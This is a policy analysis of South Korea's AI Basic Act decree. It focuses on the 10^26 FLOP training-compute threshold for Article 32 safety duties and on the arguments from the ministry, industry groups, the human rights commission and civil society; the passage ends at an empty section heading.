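# Positions on the 10^26 FLOP threshold in South Korea's draft AI Basic Act decree

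## The 10^26 FLOP rule and the ministry's case for it

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a framework law on artificial intelligence, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the Korean AI industry through research money, training data, data centres and designated clusters for AI firms. A shorter part puts duties on companies that build or use AI. The duties in Article 32 apply only to AI trained with a very large amount of computation, and the Act leaves that amount to a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which drafts the decree and enforces the Act, proposed 10^26 floating-point operations in 2025. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion.

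Korean and foreign companies, civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, an independent state body, commented on the draft decree, though many wrote mostly about parts other than the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

### Act, decree, notice, guidelines

*South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the drafts by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the four kinds of document that set out the rule, in order: the Act, the decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The Act creates the duty, and the decree fills in what the Act leaves open, including the compute threshold. The notices specify what an operator must document and when it must file. The guidelines, which are not binding, add methods, examples and forms.

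Article 32 applies to an "AI business operator", meaning a firm that develops AI or offers products and services that use it. An operator whose AI is covered must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. The article's third paragraph leaves the details to a notice, according to *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a submission by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

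MSIT published a first draft of that safety notice, including filing deadlines, in September 2025. According to Baker Botts, filings would be due three months after "confirmation" (presumably that the AI is covered), one month after a material change or new risk, seven days after a serious incident, and annually after that. The notice was still a draft in August 2026.

The penalties are small. Cooley, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about US$21,000) and lists the grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, defying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. The list does not include neglecting the Article 32 duties themselves, so a developer that skipped its risk assessment could presumably be fined only after defying an order to carry it out.

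The Act also covers foreign developers whose AI affects users or the market in Korea. Those with no office in the country must appoint a representative once they pass any one of several size tests, such as annual revenue of a trillion won or a million Korean users a day. The representative's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results, according to *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The Act does not apply to AI used solely for defence or national security.

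### Draft Article 23 and the two further conditions

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release that opened the formal comment period, summarizes draft Article 23. The safety duties apply to AI systems trained with cumulative compute of 10^26 floating-point operations "or more", but "even when meeting this threshold", an AI may face further tests that depend on the state of the technology and the level of risk.

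There are two such tests. The AI must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights. Both ideas were in the September 2025 package. Baker Botts found "additional risk-based criteria for frontier systems" alongside the compute figure in the draft safety notice. Asia Business Daily's 8 September report, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, mentioned both advanced technology and significant effects on life, safety or rights.

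Under the decree as adopted, the rule covers only AI that meets all three conditions, but English accounts of the September drafts are unclear on this. Baker Botts at one point described the rule as covering systems above 10^26 FLOPs "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would let the ministry reach a small but dangerous model. The newspaper's wording suggested a similar reading. But the ministry's own summary makes sense only if the further tests apply in addition to the compute threshold. Shin & Kim's account of the adopted decree joins the three conditions with "and" (the provision is now Article 24), and BSA likewise wrote that Article 32 applies to AI that meets all of them.

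Meeting the compute threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient for Article 32 to apply. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the article however dangerous it is, and so does a model trained with twice the threshold if it fails either of the other two tests. Unlike the compute calculation, those tests require judgement.

### What the number counts

Cumulative training compute is the sum of every floating-point operation spent on training a model. Developers commonly estimate it with a short formula:

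C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Only active parameters count because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given piece of text, and the rest require no computation. Tokens are the pieces into which a developer splits the training text, each roughly a short word or part of a word.

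The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

which is 10^26 for most purposes, though strictly it is one per cent short. Another third of a trillion tokens would close the gap. For contrast, a small model of 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 4.2 × 10^23, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. A company building models of that size has no need to count carefully.

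A company near the threshold does need to measure its compute. According to Baker Botts, the September draft guidelines offered three ways to do so: theoretical estimation (such as the formula above), empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs.

Several published accounts mistake the threshold for a measure of computing speed. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes it as 10^26 operations per second and adds a note defining FLOPs as a measure of speed. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece by Min, a Korean privacy lawyer, also uses "per second". The mistake is easy to make because engineers write FLOPS for a computer's speed, and because an English version of the ministry's November release has the same error in its main text, although the attached summary gives the correct unit.

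The rule could cover real developers if 10^26 is a total number of operations, but it would cover nobody if 10^26 is a number of operations per second. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach a total of 10^26 in about 29 days, which is a plausible training run. To perform 10^26 operations every second, the developer would need 2.5 million such clusters.

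### High-performance AI and high-impact AI

Two categories with similar names are also often confused. "High-performance AI" usually means AI above the compute threshold, which may therefore be subject to the Article 32 duties (Shin & Kim call it "large-scale" AI). "High-impact AI" is defined by use, regardless of training compute. It covers AI that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending.

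The duties for high-impact AI, set out in Articles 33 to 35, are also different. Operators must check whether their product is high-impact. If it is, they need a risk management plan, a way of explaining results to users, user protection measures, human supervision, and records kept for five years. These articles could cover a small program that ranks job applicants, even if its training compute was a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, but might impose no duties on a general-purpose model far above the threshold until someone used it in a listed field. Lee points out that one system could fall into both categories and be subject to both sets of duties.

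*Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, treats the compute threshold as a test for high-impact AI that "automatically" makes a model high-risk. Both points are wrong. The threshold belongs to Article 32, not to the definition of high-impact AI, and a model must also meet two other conditions. Correcting these errors does not answer the separate objection that compute is not a sensible thing to measure.

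### The same figure abroad

Korea did not invent the compute threshold. Three earlier rules matter for the comparison.

| Rule | Line | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties; the provider can contest the presumption |
| US executive order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | Developers had to report training plans and safety test results to the federal government |
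| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (signed September 2025) | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents; those with revenue above US$500 million owe more |
| Korea's draft decree | 10^26 | Article 32 duties, if the AI also meets the two further conditions |

The EU's threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is ten times lower. The 500-billion-parameter model in the example above would cross it after 3.3 trillion tokens, a tenth of the way through its training. Crossing the EU threshold creates a presumption that the provider must then argue against, whereas a model that crosses Korea's must still meet two more conditions. California also uses 10^26, but its law has no test of state-of-the-art technology and no test of broad risk for a particular model, so the Korean rule is narrower on this point.

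### How the draft became law

According to Lee, MSIT had planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but missed the date. It presented one on 8 September to the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body. On 17 September it published the rest of the package, two notices and five guidelines, and opened a survey on the whole package. The legislative notice, the formal comment period that Korean law requires for a decree, ran for 40 days from 12 November to 22 December. The ministry accepted comments on the notices and guidelines until 21 January 2026. The Act and the decree took effect the next day.

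The schedule was tight, as operators learned of the proposed threshold four and a half months before it was due to apply to them. However, an official told Asia Business Daily that, before then, a task force of more than 80 outside experts had worked on the drafts and the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings.

### The ministry's reasons

MSIT presented the decree primarily as industrial policy. In its November release, the ministry wrote that it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree a cornerstone for making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The release also puts support for research, data and clusters first and safety third.

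From this follows the principle of minimum regulation, which officials repeated at every stage. The ministry said it had kept to the minimum necessary requirements and tried to remove overlaps, so that an operator that meets similar duties under certain other laws counts as having met them under the AI Basic Act. It also said it wanted to make vague provisions concrete in order to reduce risk for business. A compute threshold suits both aims fairly well. It confines the heaviest safety duties to a handful of very large training runs, and most firms can tell at a glance that they are nowhere near it. (The two further conditions cut the number of covered firms again, but they give back some of the vagueness.)

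Setting the threshold in the decree also supports the ministry's case, because the government can change it without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act. This flexibility is useful given how fast training compute grows, and the ministry promised to keep collecting opinions during the first year with revisions in mind.

Another argument for the threshold is consistency with rules abroad. *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (Jeon, 2025) notes the government's stated intention to adapt its rules to trends in the United States, the EU and Japan. This would benefit developers that sell worldwide, because those already tracking their compute against California's 10^26 FLOP threshold would not have to track a different one for Korea. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reported in November 2026 that New York had begun registering companies under its upcoming AI safety law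 and that Australia was preparing to make risk assessment and incident reporting compulsory. These developments make legal duties for frontier AI look less unusual than they did in 2025, but they don't show that those duties should begin at 10^26 FLOP.

The ministry's November release explains the choice of threshold in one sentence, saying that the ministry had considered advances in AI technology and overseas regulatory trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The attached summary cites both the EU's 10^25 threshold and California's 10^26, but the ministry did not say why it chose the higher one. It also did not explain what a model might be able to do at 10^26 that it could not do at 10^25, or name any model, Korean or foreign, that met the threshold.

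The American precedent looks even weaker given the timing. When MSIT presented its draft on 8 September 2025, President Trump had already revoked the 2023 order, and California's governor did not sign the state's law until 29 September. The "U.S. standard" at that point was a revoked order and some pending bills. California's law was in force by the time Korea's took effect, so the comparison then held, though partly by luck.

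On the day the Act took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials also regarded legal safety obligations for frontier AI as a world first. This holds only if the comparison is limited to countries, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and California's law since the start of January.

The last part of the ministry's case is the grace period. In November the ministry promised not to impose administrative fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, and to run a support centre where firms could ask how the law applied to them. By January, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, MSIT was also holding off on fact-finding investigations, except in rare cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights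 violations. Min quotes an official document from the September package that describes the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The duties themselves applied from 22 January 2026, as Jeon had warned they would, so a covered developer that did nothing would be breaking the law even if nobody checked. Some commenters wanted the duties suspended as well, but the ministry refused. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

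## Industry's case against a compute threshold

BSA made the fullest argument against the threshold in a submission on 22 December 2025, the last day of the legislative notice. BSA has more than 40 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and many firms that mostly sell business software, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Zoom. About one of the submission's eleven pages covers the threshold. Most of the rest deals with labels on AI-generated content, high-impact AI, domestic representatives and inspections.

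This submission was BSA's third of the year. BSA (2025) first wrote in March, before MSIT published any draft, and again in October about the September package. Two other American bodies also objected to the threshold that autumn: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body in Washington, and the think tank ITIF, which objected at length in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025).

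| Who and when (2025) | Written in answer to | Request on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BSA, 21 March | No draft yet | Set it suitably high, and apply the duties only to truly high-impact AI |
| ITIF, 29 September | September drafts | Amend the Act to remove compute as the test |
| BSA, 2 October | September drafts | Reconsider the use of compute |
| CCIA, October | September drafts | Replace compute with a test of capabilities, or at least narrow the rule |
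| BSA, 22 December | Legislative notice | Move away from compute, and let operators show that a model poses no serious risk |

### BSA's argument

BSA argues that training compute has no direct correlation with the risk a model poses, whether that risk arises in pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) or from later changes to the model. It also argues that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date, so the government will have to revise it repeatedly. These revisions would make it harder for companies to plan investment and make technical decisions, and BSA expects small and medium-sized firms to find this especially difficult.

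BSA also wanted the safety duties to fall on AI models rather than on the systems that companies build from them. A model is the underlying technology, while a system combines one or more models with other components for a particular purpose. One large language model might be used in hundreds of systems, including translation apps, chatbots and coding tools.

Finally, BSA asked for a simple review procedure in which an operator could submit evidence, test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no risk of broad and serious harm. BSA said this would bring South Korea's rules closer to the EU's law, under which a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk.

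### How much of it holds

BSA wrote that a compute threshold assumes a heavily trained model is automatically high-impact AI. But BSA had just listed the draft safety notice's two other conditions, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad and serious effects, so compute alone would not bring a model under Article 32. BSA also named the wrong category, since Article 32 is not about high-impact AI.

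BSA's point about correlation still has some force, because the further conditions can only reduce the number of models the rule covers. If compute tracks risk as poorly as BSA claims, the rule will miss some dangerous models. BSA did not draw this conclusion or say whether its preferred "risk-based" approach would extend the duties to smaller models.

The complaint that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated is about half right. As training runs grow, more ordinary models will pass 10^26 FLOP, but many of them will no longer be state of the art, so the rule should not cover them even if the threshold stays the same. But if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, those models will stay outside the rule until the government lowers the threshold.

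The argument about small firms makes more sense when combined with the point about models and systems. On its own it looks weak, because most small firms are so far below the threshold that no likely revision would reach them. But the draft applied to AI systems, and an "AI business operator" can be a firm that merely offers a product using someone else's AI. A start-up that built a chatbot on a covered model might reasonably wonder whether it had to assess the model's risks too. Putting the duties on models would settle the question and would also spare those BSA members that build on other companies' models.

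BSA's request for a review procedure under Article 32 is the strongest, because the two further conditions call for judgement and the ministry may judge differently from the developer. The draft decree already offered a similar procedure for high-impact AI. According to ITIF, an operator could ask MSIT whether its product was high-impact, expect an answer within 30 days (longer in complex cases), and ask for a second review if it disagreed.

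This request is in some tension, though, with the one about models. In October BSA had complained that the draft guidelines told operators to judge serious effects partly by a system's intended use, which is hard to do for a model with many possible uses. If the duties fell on models, every covered developer would face that difficulty.

### How BSA's position moved

In March, BSA accepted that there would be a threshold and wanted a high one. Its complaint was about the EU, whose threshold of 10^25 it considered too low because new models were already reaching it, including models that posed no real danger. (BSA's submissions also make the "per second" mistake.)

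It also asked MSIT to confine Article 32 to "truly high-impact" AI, whatever the compute threshold. For example, it said a weather-forecasting model should not count as high-impact even if it uses enormous compute, whereas a much smaller system that decides who gets a loan might. The Act already covers the loan system, because it lists lending among the fields for high-impact AI.

The September drafts contained much of what BSA had wanted. MSIT proposed a threshold ten times the EU's and added a test of serious risk, although that test differed from the Act's definition of high-impact AI. In October, BSA asked the ministry to avoid simple compute thresholds altogether, without explaining the change. The two positions are compatible in principle, since BSA had argued from the start that compute alone should not decide the matter. But BSA objected to thresholds after asking for a high one and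 getting it, so it was probably bargaining to some extent.

BSA's October and December submissions argue against the compute threshold in almost the same words but make different requests. In October, BSA wanted clearer criteria for "grave" effects, matched to those for the impact assessments in Article 35. It also wanted operators to keep their safety documents in-house and hand them over only if MSIT was investigating actual harm, because it thought yearly filings and a report within a month of each new risk would divert effort from managing risk to paperwork. The December section on Article 32 omits both requests and adds the review procedure. BSA said in December that it was restating its earlier positions, so it had not necessarily dropped the two requests.

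### What the ministry could not change

BSA and CCIA both asked MSIT to move away from compute in the decree, but the Act itself contains the compute test. CCIA quotes Article 32, which covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute is "at least the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". The decree had to set that standard, and the ministry could choose a very high number and add conditions, as it did. It could not replace compute with a different kind of test unless the National Assembly amended the Act.

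The request about models has the same difficulty, because the word "systems" also comes from the Act. CCIA's suggested redraft of the decree changes "systems" to "models" even in the phrase the decree quotes from the Act.

ITIF's longer report asked the National Assembly, the right body for the request, to amend Article 32. Two days later, ITIF wrote in a column for the Korean publication TechM that regulators could still "drop the compute threshold".

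### ITIF and CCIA

ITIF makes much the same case as BSA, but in more detail. It argues that compute measures the resources used to train a model, not what happens once people use it. Citing Stanford University researchers, it adds that compute does not reliably predict a model's abilities or risks. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, ITIF says, so a threshold suited to language models might miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would catch many harmless systems. It also argues that developers can greatly change a model's effects through fine-tuning, a short round of further training that adds little to the total compute.

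ITIF also says that faster chips and more efficient algorithms will make today's thresholds obsolete. Faster chips make large training runs cheaper, so more models will pass 10^26 FLOP and the rule will cover too many of them. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the rule will miss some models it should cover. A government could not correct both problems by changing the threshold alone.

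In its column, ITIF compared the threshold to regulating aeroplanes by the size of their fuel tanks. That criticism would be fair if the rule declared every model above 10^26 FLOP unsafe, but Article 32 only uses the number to help decide who must look for risks.

As a replacement, ITIF proposes that Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after release in the fields where mistakes matter most, track failures and publish its findings. Such tests could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, because a model may behave differently in a hospital or a bank. But they would begin only after the public had started using the model, whereas Article 32 requires the operator to manage risks throughout the life cycle. Testing by field might also miss dangers of a general-purpose model that do not belong to any one field. Korea could add these tests and keep the developers' own duties, since ITIF's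 argument for testing does not require the Assembly to remove them.

CCIA conceded that the requirements for covered systems are "themselves not onerous" and match what the industry already does voluntarily, but it objected to who would have to meet them. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered as capable as models Korea would treat as high-risk, but that would not be covered because its developer had used less compute. CCIA argued that the rule would therefore apply mainly to American companies and not to their Korean and Chinese competitors, which could breach Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States.

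The rule may not have burdened anyone when CCIA wrote. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the 10^26 FLOP standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. The threshold is also the same for developers of every nationality. In practice, American developers might still be the first to pass it, but it is hard to see how that would harm them if the duties are as light as CCIA says. CCIA proposed assessing AI by its capabilities instead. If DeepSeek-V3 is as capable as CCIA says, that approach would subject it to the duties, but it would not exempt any American model of similar ability.

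CCIA also listed what it wanted if MSIT kept the threshold:

- The rule should apply to base models only, and leave out fine-tuned versions of them. CCIA feared that a rule about systems would mix up the compute used for training, fine-tuning and running a model, and would force developers to repeat the same risk assessment for every system built on it.
- The decree itself should state all three conditions. In September the tests of technology and risk were in the draft safety notice, a lower-ranking document.
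- MSIT should design the threshold with industry and review it periodically.

The second request partly supports BSA's unease about the draft, because a decree would have protected a developer that relied on the risk test better than a notice would. However, CCIA's request that the decree require regular reviews conflicts with BSA's argument that repeated revision is one of the main drawbacks of a threshold.

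### Korean companies had other worries

Most of Korean industry's many published complaints about the Act concerned high-impact AI, labelling and the lack of time to prepare. Korea JoongAng Daily's *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025) quotes an official at a Korean internet company who compared compliance to building "a skyscraper without a blueprint". The head of an AI start-up doubted that the country had enough experts to decide which products were high-impact, and thought it would be unbearable to go through an official procedure each time a service changed. None of the complaints in the article concerns the compute threshold, and the newspaper did not name the companies, so the article cannot show what any particular Korean developer thought of 10^26 FLOP.

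Startup Alliance, a network for Korean start-ups, surveyed 101 AI start-ups about their readiness for the Act. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, only 2 per cent were preparing a plan, 48.5 per cent did not know the details, and another 48.5 per cent knew about the law but had not responded adequately. These figures concern the Act as a whole and provide little evidence about Article 32, which few if any of the firms could expect to face as developers. The alliance's policy analyst, Jung Ju-yeon, told Korea JoongAng Daily that start-ups in health care and education could easily fall into the high-impact category, and that firms would avoid such fields from the planning stage.

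BSA argued that a moving threshold would hurt small firms, but the body that represents Korean start-ups was worried about a category that does not depend on compute. Financial News' *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial that called for caution, likewise focuses on labels and the unclear meaning of high-impact AI and does not mention the threshold.

Two larger associations commented before a threshold figure had been proposed. The Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper opposing the Act in December 2024, five days after the National Assembly passed it. In February 2025, its chairman, Park Seong-ho, told a parliamentary hearing that the decree should clearly define whom the rules covered, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

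The Korea Software Industry Association (KOSA) asked companies and civic groups for their opinions on the coming decree, including its safety duty. Venture Square's *Korea Software Industry Association Opens AI Basic Law Subordinate Law Opinion Collection* quotes KOSA's chairman on the need to balance safety with innovation, but KOSA took no position on the threshold in that announcement.

This lack of interest is most likely because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP did not affect most Korean firms. BSA came closest to welcoming the threshold in March, when it asked for a high one, but by October it wanted no compute threshold.

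### The call to suspend the duties

BSA opened its December submission with a request it had not made in October, asking the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain the main duties on companies, including those in Article 32. BSA argued that the grace period for fines would not work as a moratorium because MSIT could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue corrective orders, all of which could expose sensitive information and harm a company's reputation. Companies would also have less than a month between the end of the comment period and when the law takes effect.

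Others asked for smaller concessions or a longer grace period. ITIF wanted warnings and guidance to come before fines. CCIA asked MSIT not to enforce the rules for at least six months and preferably a year, because it did not expect the decree and about 400 pages of guidelines to be final before December. Park had called for a grace period of two to three years.

The grace period met ITIF's request. The later pause on most investigations gave CCIA roughly what it had wanted and resolved part of BSA's complaint. MSIT presumably could not have suspended the duties by decree, because the Act itself sets the date they begin.

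BSA's case for suspension was also weaker for Article 32 than for the rest of the Act. BSA cited the European Commission's proposal to postpone the EU's rules on high-risk AI, which resemble Korea's rules on high-impact AI. Article 32 more closely resembles the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. A start-up with a month to learn whether its medical software was high-impact had good reason to want more time, but the developers nearest to 10^26 FLOP were among the world's largest AI companies and, according to CCIA, were already doing most of what Article 32 required.

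## Civil society and the human rights commission on a decree that covers too little

In summer 2025, before BSA proposed suspending the duties, the National Assembly was considering a revision to suspend some of the Act's duties on companies. On 1 September the NHRCK sent the Speaker a resolution asking for "careful consideration", according to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025).

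The commission issued its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December, a day before the legislative notice closed. Eight days later, more than a dozen civil society groups urged the government to adopt the opinion in full, in a joint statement titled *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The signatories included the Digital Justice Network, the Institute for Digital Rights, the civic group PSPD, the digital committee of the lawyers' group MINBYUN, a health insurance workers' union and the Consumers Union of Korea. The groups summarized the opinion as eight recommendations, one of which concerns the compute threshold.

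### The request for 10^25

The commission wanted MSIT to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure. It did not ask for criteria other than compute. According to the groups' summary, it argued that the safety duties should apply more broadly because AI at 10^26 "does not currently exist in Korea".

This could mean that no Korean company had trained such a model, or that nobody in Korea was using one. The first would be a weak reason to lower the threshold, because the Act also covers foreign developers whose AI affects Korean users. The second is a stronger reason, because the safety duty would then apply to no one and give no protection. But officials already expected some models to reach 10^26 soon, and a government might reasonably want a rule for very large models in place before they arrive.

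MSIT had the power to grant this request, unlike BSA's and CCIA's requests to drop compute as a criterion. It kept 10^26 without explaining why it preferred the higher figure. BSA had come closest to giving a reason in March, when it called the EU's threshold too low.

The lower threshold might also have added fewer models than the commission hoped. According to the groups, the commission's request left the two further conditions unchanged, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would still have had to meet both. Under the EU's rule, passing the compute threshold is enough for a model to be presumed to pose a risk.

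### The other seven recommendations

The rest of the opinion concerns other parts of the decree. The last column below gives the Ministry of Science and ICT's position from its November release, which came out before the opinion and so is not a direct response to it.

| Subject | What the commission wanted | The ministry's position |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Define the fields concretely, and include at least some uses that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Judge each case by field, severity and frequency of risk; settle detailed criteria with other ministries |
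| Affected people | Protect job applicants, patients and loan applicants in the duties of high-impact operators | Impact assessments must identify affected groups |
| Defence and security | Narrow the exemption, and have the National AI Strategy Committee review which AI qualifies | The EU's law has a similar exemption |
| Records and cooperation | Keep documents for ten years, not five; turn a duty to "make efforts" to cooperate into a binding one | Five years |
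| Impact assessments | Check the system's intended purpose, assess again before major changes, and let public bodies request documents | Operators assess their own products, with state help towards the cost |
| Investigations | Delete exceptions that the Act does not authorize | No investigation is needed where evidence is already sufficient or a complaint has an improper purpose |
| Expertise | Include human rights experts on the committee, in impact assessments and in drafting guidelines | The ministry had consulted civic groups and experts |

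The comparison with the EU addresses only part of the criticism of the defence exemption. The commission accepted that there would be an exemption, but objected that the heads of the intelligence service, defence ministry and police would have too much freedom to decide what it covered.

Cooley points out that operators of high-impact AI need only "make efforts" to carry out impact assessments, so the assessments give affected people less than the table may suggest. The ministry's November summary gives the rights to health and education as examples of what an assessment might cover, which makes the draft broader than one of its critics said. In *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (2026), a January 2026 interview by the health researcher Kim Seong-yi, Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, complained that the ministry's drafts confined assessments to matters such as privacy and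 discrimination and left out social rights such as health.

### What the groups asked for themselves

Civil society groups first wrote to MSIT before it had proposed a threshold. In April 2025 they asked for a wider definition of high-impact AI, more safeguards, and a place in the drafting for people they recommended, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). MLex does not list compute among their demands.

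Digital rights, labour and women's groups filed further opinions on the draft decree. The joint statement mentions these filings but not what they asked for on the threshold. The signatories endorsed 10^25, since they wanted the government to adopt every recommendation, but they added no argument of their own for it. They wrote about errors and bias in AI decisions, exceptions they thought went beyond the Act, and a ministry they believed listened mainly to industry.

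Oh Byoung-il, then president of the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, came closer to the subject of Article 32 in an article for APC, an international network of digital rights groups. Oh wrote that the newly passed Act lacked, among other things, duties on general-purpose AI such as disclosing training data. A disclosure duty would fall on some of the same developers as Article 32, but it would let outsiders see what had gone into a model, whereas Article 32 requires the developer to look for dangers and report to the ministry. Oh did not say how large a model should be before either duty applied.

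In the Stimson Center paper, Lee reports that civil society groups complained of "ineffective thresholds", but Lee does not name the groups or say which thresholds they meant. This does not establish broad opposition to the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

### The hospital and the patient

Chang considers the Act's biggest fault to be that it puts no duties on organizations that only use AI. In the interview with Kim, Chang describes a global company such as Microsoft developing a general-purpose model, a Korean company such as KT adapting it for the local market, and a hospital buying the result. Under the ministry's drafts, responsibility extends no further than KT, because the hospital is only a "user", although it may rely on the AI to decide whether a patient has surgery.

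The patient is what Chang calls an "affected person", someone on whom others use AI. The Act defines this term but gives such people no specific protection, as both Chang and Oh complain. A misdiagnosed patient could not use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital. Chang says the same happens in hiring, where public bodies have told rejected applicants that a supplier's program gave them a B.

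A lower compute threshold would do little for either person. A diagnostic or hiring program may need only a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP, in which case Article 32 would not cover it under either threshold. If the program ran on a model large enough to be covered, the model's developer would have to assess and reduce its risks, which might prevent some errors. But the developer would send the results to MSIT, and the patient would still have no right to an explanation from the hospital.

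When the legislative notice opened, Sangeun Lee (2025) reported the same gap in the Korean newspaper Hankyung, in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*. Lee wrote that hospitals using AI for diagnosis, companies using it in hiring and banks using it for loans did not even have to explain that use. Chang says that under the EU's law, organizations in their position must provide explanations and keep documents.

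As Chang paraphrases it, the ministry reasoned that users have only taken a technology and used it. The ministry also wanted to avoid making two companies do the same work. Under its draft, if a developer of high-impact AI meets its obligations, the company offering a service with that AI counts as having met them too. This makes sense for paperwork about how a model works but less sense for human supervision, because a developer cannot supervise how a hospital's staff use its product.

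Industry partly agreed with the critics on this point. CCIA asked MSIT to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their services, and to reserve the word "user" for the product's final recipient. Both CCIA, which wanted legal certainty, and Chang, who wanted rights for patients, thought the decree divided responsibility badly. In November 2026, after the decree was drafted, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee was still arguing that it was unclear who bore which duties, and that victims had no way to obtain redress when an AI acting on its own caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

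### Surveillance, bans and fines

Critics in Hankyung's report called the regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because the ministry added no fields to the ten that the Act lists for high-impact AI, although the Act allows the decree to add more. The newspaper gave the example of Hyundai Steel, which had deployed robot patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant that August. Critics saw the robots as a way to monitor workers. The robots would probably not count as high-impact, because the ministry's guidelines generally left out surveillance technology that did not directly endanger life or physical safety. This complaint does not depend on training compute, because small models can be used to monitor workers as effectively as large ones.

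Oh, by then director of the Digital Justice Network, told the newspaper that the Act contained "no prohibitions whatsoever", whereas the EU bans uses such as emotion recognition at work and at school. Lawyers outside the campaign see the same difference. *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (Mulrenan, 2026) quotes Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association, who counts eight prohibited practices in the EU's law and no equivalent in Korea's. MSIT could hardly have created such bans in a decree. The commission's request to treat emotion recognition as high-impact was more practical, though it would have regulated the practice rather than banned it.

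According to Hankyung, industry replied that regulation would "hinder AI competitiveness". A Seoul lawyer quoted by Mulrenan likewise says the duties are light in order to support growth, and notes that only six of the Act's 43 articles impose obligations on business. These are presumably Articles 31 to 36, which BSA wanted suspended. If so, granting BSA's request would have suspended nearly everything that the civil society groups considered too weak.

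Critics also objected to the grace period for fines, which the ministry had defended as giving companies time to prepare. Lee argues for phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead of extending the grace period beyond January 2027. She compares Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros. This criticism is relevant to Article 32 because a developer worth billions could ignore a 30 million won fine whether the threshold was 10^25 or 10^26.

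Lee illustrates the Act's weakness with Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would only have required a label on the images. Although it sets no penalty for making them, Lee notes that another Korean law already does, with up to five years in prison for people who make such images to distribute them.

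The state may also be unable to enforce the duties it has. 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* that all eight people handling high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency, a public body that supports the ministry, also had other jobs there. The agency's head told a parliamentary audit in October that it would consider hiring more.

### A dispute over consultation

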